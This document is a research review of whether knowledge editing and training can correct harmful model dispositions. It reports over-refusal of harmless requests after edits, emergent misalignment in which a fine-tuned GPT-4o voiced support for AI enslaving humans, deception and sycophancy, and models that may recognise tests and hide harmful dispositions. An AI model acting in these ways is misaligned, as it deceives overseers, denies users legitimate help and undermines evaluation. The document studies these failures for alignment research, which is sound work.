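A model that repeats one word for a whole page gives no harmful advice, so a safety classifier will usually rate its output as safe. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, call this pseudo-detoxification. In their example, a model asked how to hack a cash machine answers "Car. Car. Car. Car." They tested DINM and a form of single-layer fine-tuning called FT-M on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and added a detector for severe repetition.

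They first edited the models with 50 items from SafeEdit. With a learning rate of 0.0005 and ten training steps, DINM removed nearly all the unsafe responses, but Llama-3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 7B then produced almost nothing but repetition. Only Qwen2 7B gave safe responses without noticeable repetition.

Dong and colleagues then tried five learning rates and between 1 and 15 steps. Stronger edits generally produced fewer unsafe responses but more repetition, while the lowest learning rates left many unsafe responses regardless of the number of steps. They propose counting both problems as failures. In an invented example, an edit reduces the number of unsafe responses from 30 to 2 out of 50 but makes 40 responses repetitive. The success rate measured by a safety classifier would be 96%, but the number of failures would have risen from 30 to 42.

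This casts some doubt on the original results for DINM but doesn't overturn them. Wang and colleagues measured fluency by the variety of word sequences in a response, and Mistral's score fell from 5.34 to 4.58 after editing. A response that repeated a single word would score about zero, so most responses from their edited models can't have been that repetitive.

In a second experiment, Dong and colleagues applied ten edits to each model, one after another, and tested it on all ten unsafe requests after each edit. The number of failures should have fallen steadily, but with DINM it did so only in Llama-2 7B. Three models became badly repetitive. In Ministral, the edits seemed to interfere with one another, and unsafe responses became more common. Even Qwen2 got worse after the eighth edit. The researchers tried only one random order of edits, but a method that fails after so few isn't ready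 for regular use.

The third experiment used 100 items in nine languages. When the edit and the test were in the same language, only DINM on Qwen2 worked consistently. Other models did much worse, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and some edits made them less safe. Edits in English mostly failed to protect the models in other languages, again except for DINM on Qwen2. These results are less encouraging than those from the translation experiments with DAMA, where edits made in one language reduced gender stereotyping in others.

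These results have the same problem as Yan and colleagues' long sequences of debiasing edits, where damage to the model could be mistaken for a reduction in bias. If researchers measure only the unwanted behaviour, they can't tell a corrected model from a broken one.

### Training that leaves toxic components in place

The case for editing toxicity rests partly on a claim about the alternative, training with a method such as DPO. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how DPO makes GPT2-medium less toxic. They first trained a linear probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They then picked out the 128 of the model's 98,304 MLP value vectors that were most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors make insults and obscenities more likely when a matching key activates them.

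Subtracting one such vector from the model's last-layer activations lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered the score to 0.245, and DPO lowered it to 0.208. All three methods raised perplexity by about the same amount. Subtracting the probe's single direction achieved 85% of the reduction that DPO did, so toxicity has a fairly simple representation in this small model.

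DPO barely changed the toxic value vectors, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. But together, the many small changes to the weights shifted the activations so that they matched the toxic keys less well. Suppose a key's product with the incoming vector was 0.8 before training and is −0.1 afterwards (invented figures). The layer turns a negative product into roughly zero, so the value vector now adds almost nothing to the output. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the model's capacity for toxic text and doesn't remove it. An input that pushed the activations back towards the toxic keys could make the model produce toxic text again.

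Wang and colleagues propose that DINM, by contrast, partly erases toxicity. In Mistral, they found that DPO and fine-tuning changed the activity entering the toxic layer's second MLP matrix but hardly changed the matrix itself. DINM left the incoming activity the same but reduced the matrix's toxicity, as measured by a probe, by 2.72%.

Part of this contrast follows from the design of DINM, which changes only that matrix and so can't affect what reaches the matrix from earlier in the model when the text is the same. The 2.72% reduction is very small compared with the change in behaviour, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is hypothetical. Lee and colleagues' result gives a good reason to look for more permanent changes than DPO makes, but it doesn't show that located edits provide them. Their result also fits the evidence on covert bias, where training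 improved what models wrote about a group when it was named but left their associations with the group's dialect about the same.

### Personality and moral judgement

In 2023, Mao and colleagues tried to edit the personality traits of neuroticism, extraversion and agreeableness by changing the opinions a model expresses on particular topics. They used example answers that show the desired trait. This gives the editor a concrete target, but making a model sound anxious about one topic is closer to changing a stored answer than to changing a personality, since an anxious person is anxious about many things. Persona vectors fit the idea of a trait better because they act on a model's activations whatever the topic.

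In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), Huang, Tan and colleagues edited language models' moral behaviour. They collected 1,001 scenarios from ten existing datasets, ranging from everyday social norms to ambiguous dilemmas. Some edits changed the action a model chooses in a scenario, and others changed its judgement of a given action. The methods included ROME, FT-M and in-context editing, which puts the desired behaviour in the prompt.

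ROME and FT-M succeeded in most scenarios, whether the target answer was ethical or harmful, so small internal changes can weaken safe behaviour as well as strengthen it. ROME may do better here than with stereotypes because a judgement such as "wrong" is short, like the answer to a factual question, while Yan and colleagues' stereotype targets were much longer.

Huang and colleagues also made a single edit and then tested the model on other scenarios. They found broad changes in its moral accuracy, the percentage of its answers that match the accepted ones. Among the moral categories they compared, justice and virtue were the easiest to change, and duties and obligations were the hardest.

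They present this as evidence that editing can be both precise and far-reaching, but the two claims conflict. Their own definition of a successful edit requires that the model's behavior not change on any input outside the scope of the edit. An edit to one scenario that changes the answers to hundreds of others fails on locality, even if the editor likes the new answers.

The broad change may also have a simple cause. A ROME edit affects other inputs whose keys overlap with the edited one, and moral questions probably share much of their wording, so an edit that makes "wrong" a more likely answer for one action could make it more likely for all of them. The datasets have roughly equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable actions, so a model that always answered "wrong" would score about 50%. A fall to that level would show that the edit had affected many answers, but not that the model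 had adopted worse values. A fall well below 50% would be better evidence of a change in values, because the model would have to distinguish right from wrong to choose the incorrect answer so often.

The word "agent" is also too strong for what the experiments test. The models answered questions about situations described in text but didn't carry out tasks in which an early choice affects what happens later.

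### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a narrow task can have broad effects on its behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The trained model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data asked for the insecure code for a class on security, so the model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

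Later studies traced much of the effect to a few directions in activation space. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues computed a misalignment direction from one trained model and found that removing it also reduced misaligned answers in models trained on different harmful data. Researchers at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the behaviour. They also reversed the misalignment by training the model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour.

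A shared direction would explain why the effects of training on insecure code spread so far. A model could learn to write such code by changing how it handles hundreds of kinds of programming task, or by moving its activations along one direction that already makes harmful behaviour more likely. Moving along that direction also changes its answers about many other things. If this takes a smaller change to the weights, training may find it first.

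Helena Casademunt and colleagues used this idea to limit the effect with a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. They look for directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts, judge which are irrelevant to the task, and project those out during training. Suppose the data would normally push an activation 3 units along a harmful direction. The projection keeps the activation's position along that direction at zero, so trying to move it doesn't reduce the training loss, and the model has to fit the data some other way. Preventative steering has the same aim, but adds the unwanted direction during training instead of removing it.

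The method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold, while the models still learned the task they were trained on. This is good evidence that researchers can separate a narrow behaviour from a broad disposition when they know which directions to block. But the projection only guides the training that changes the weights, and a person has to recognise the unwanted concepts in advance.

Broad effects make dispositions easier to change, because an editor doesn't have to correct every case separately. This may help someone who wants a model to be more honest everywhere. But broad effects also make it harder to change one disposition without changing others, which is a problem for someone who only wants the model to stop flattering users about their writing.

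How compactly a model represents a disposition may also depend on where the disposition came from. Emergent misalignment came from a short period of training on one kind of data, which may require only a few directions. A stereotype learned from billions of sentences could be much less compact. In Llama 2 13B, for example, 2DAMA found the stereotype signal spread over hundreds of dimensions in each edited layer.

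### How researchers correct dispositions in 2026

Developers still rely mainly on training to correct unwanted dispositions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try 1,601 methods, which gives an unusually broad picture of what works. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten problems, including sycophancy, deception, compliance with harmful requests and social bias. They could use almost any intervention in the model, including activation steering, but they couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use the benchmark data. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

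For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (best possible score − original score)

They then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks for the same problem, so a method with no effect on one benchmark scores zero overall. In LLaMA 7B, for example, DAMA removed about 98% of the stereotype coefficient, 22% of the gap on WinoBias and 12% of the excess on StereoSet. The ordinary average of these is 44%, but the geometric mean is 29%.

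For all ten problems, the agents' top method improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. Another AI model also checked conversations of one, three and five turns for bad behaviour, and the best methods scored better than the untrained models for almost every combination of problem and conversation length. Most of these gains held when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

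Chen and colleagues describe no located edits among their main types of method. Of the methods, 56% relied mainly on ordinary fine-tuning, 28% on preference training such as DPO, and 14% on self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The steps most similar to located edits were those that used directions. About 24% of methods included activation steering, and methods against harmful compliance often combined fine-tuning with edits to a direction that controls refusal.

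The best method for reducing sycophancy combined steering with training. It pushed a copy of the model away from a sycophantic direction, then trained the original to imitate the steered copy. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with restrictions on the methods to see what the agents needed. The score is the geometric mean of the closed fractions.

| What the agents could use against sycophancy | Best score |
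|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on data they created | 4.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Fine-tuning on created data, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

Most of the gain came from self-distillation, and Chen and colleagues attribute much of the rest to steering. They ran each search once, for one small model, so the exact size of each contribution is uncertain. Still, a steering direction seems to have been more useful for producing good training examples than as a correction on its own.

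Training data can also show how the right response depends on context, which a pair of sentences with one preferred ratio can't. The best method against deception used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a false statement or a true one. The model learned to correct the false statements and accept the true ones. Without the true statements, it might have learned to contradict users whatever they wrote. More than half of all the methods used matched examples of this kind.

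One of the study's ten problems was social bias. The agents tried to reduce differences in how Olmo-3-7B describes men and women in reference letters and biographies, and in how it describes people of different races. The best method also reduced bias on the unseen test, which asked for scenes between two people with occupations from WinoBias. Methods for this problem typically trained on only about 300 examples, so a correction can use very little data even when it doesn't target a specific part of the model.

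The absence of located edits is only moderate evidence against them. The agents tended to follow the most common approach in the published research, and nearly all the methods for sycophancy used the same kind of self-distillation. The agents may have neglected located edits because few papers recommend them, rather than because they tried such edits and failed.

The successful methods also lowered scores on a test of following instructions for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers' check on general ability would usually miss a fall of less than about 11 points, so it ruled out a collapse but not a serious loss.

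In a second experiment, the agents worked on a similar set of ten problems all at once in two larger models. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model incoherent, more likely to refuse harmless requests, or more likely to remark that it was being tested. The coherence check addresses the same problem as Dong and colleagues' repetition detector. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed the refusal check, and the best method that passed every check reached only 21.6. Much of the apparent improvement in safety therefore came only with more refusals of harmless requests. However, about a third of the methods improved all ten problems together, which suggests that spillover between dispositions doesn't have to be harmful.

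The study's most advanced target was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. An agent running on the slightly weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The agent could only create data, so this experiment can't show whether an edit would have worked. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training.

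### How safety-relevant dispositions differ from stereotypes

Evidence about stereotypes is an imperfect guide to whether editing could make a model honest or keep it from seeking power. Honesty and power-seeking differ from stereotyping in several ways, not all of which make editing harder.

The desired behaviour is sometimes clearer than it is for stereotypes. Most people agree that a model should refuse to help someone rob a bank, but nobody can calculate how strongly it should associate nurses with women. Editing therefore looks more promising for refusal than the record on stereotypes suggests. This advantage is smaller for honesty and sycophancy, where the right response depends on what is true.

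Safety-relevant dispositions usually depend more on context and reasoning than stereotypes do. A hiring model can ignore gender, but a model that handles questions about poisons has to distinguish a worried parent from a would-be murderer. If an edit changes the response without changing the judgement behind it, the model can refuse harmless questions, as the DINM-edited model did when asked to name the seat of a court. A model that reasons before it answers can also use information in the prompt to reach a conclusion that an edit had suppressed. Both problems make precise edits harder, so success with stereotypes would be weak evidence that edits can change safety-relevant dispositions.

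The small amount of harmful behavior left after an edit can matter either more or less when an agent acts over many steps. Suppose an edited agent has a 2% chance of a harmful action at each step, independently of the others. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If one such action is enough to cause a disaster, an edit that looks nearly perfect on single questions isn't good enough. But some harmful plans need the agent to do the wrong thing at every step. If an edit reduces the chance of that to 98% per step, a 50-step plan succeeds only about 36% of the time. The stereotype benchmarks don't cover either case, so they may make an edit look more or less effective than it is.

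A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. This is hardly a concern when a researcher compares the probabilities of "soft" and "determined" in a small model, but it matters for a capable model that could hide a harmful disposition. An edit might also make the model better at recognising tests without changing the disposition. Chen and colleagues looked for signs in the model's responses that it had noticed the test, but this check would miss a model that noticed without showing it. Good results after an edit are therefore weaker evidence about safety than about stereotypes. Bad results are still good evidence that an edit failed, since a model that behaves badly during a test isn't hiding its disposition.

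Size is the hardest difference to judge. Nearly all the debiasing edits were made to models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and most to models with 8 billion or fewer. FAST worked less well on larger models, and DAMA damaged the largest LLaMA more than the smallest while removing less of the stereotype. If that pattern continues, these results make editing look more promising than it would be for the most advanced models. But larger models might represent concepts such as honesty more cleanly, which would make those concepts easier to target. Training doesn't seem to become less effective with size. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the best acceptable score was higher for the 72-billion-parameter model (38.7) than for the 32-billion-parameter one (21.6), although the models came from different families and started from different baselines.
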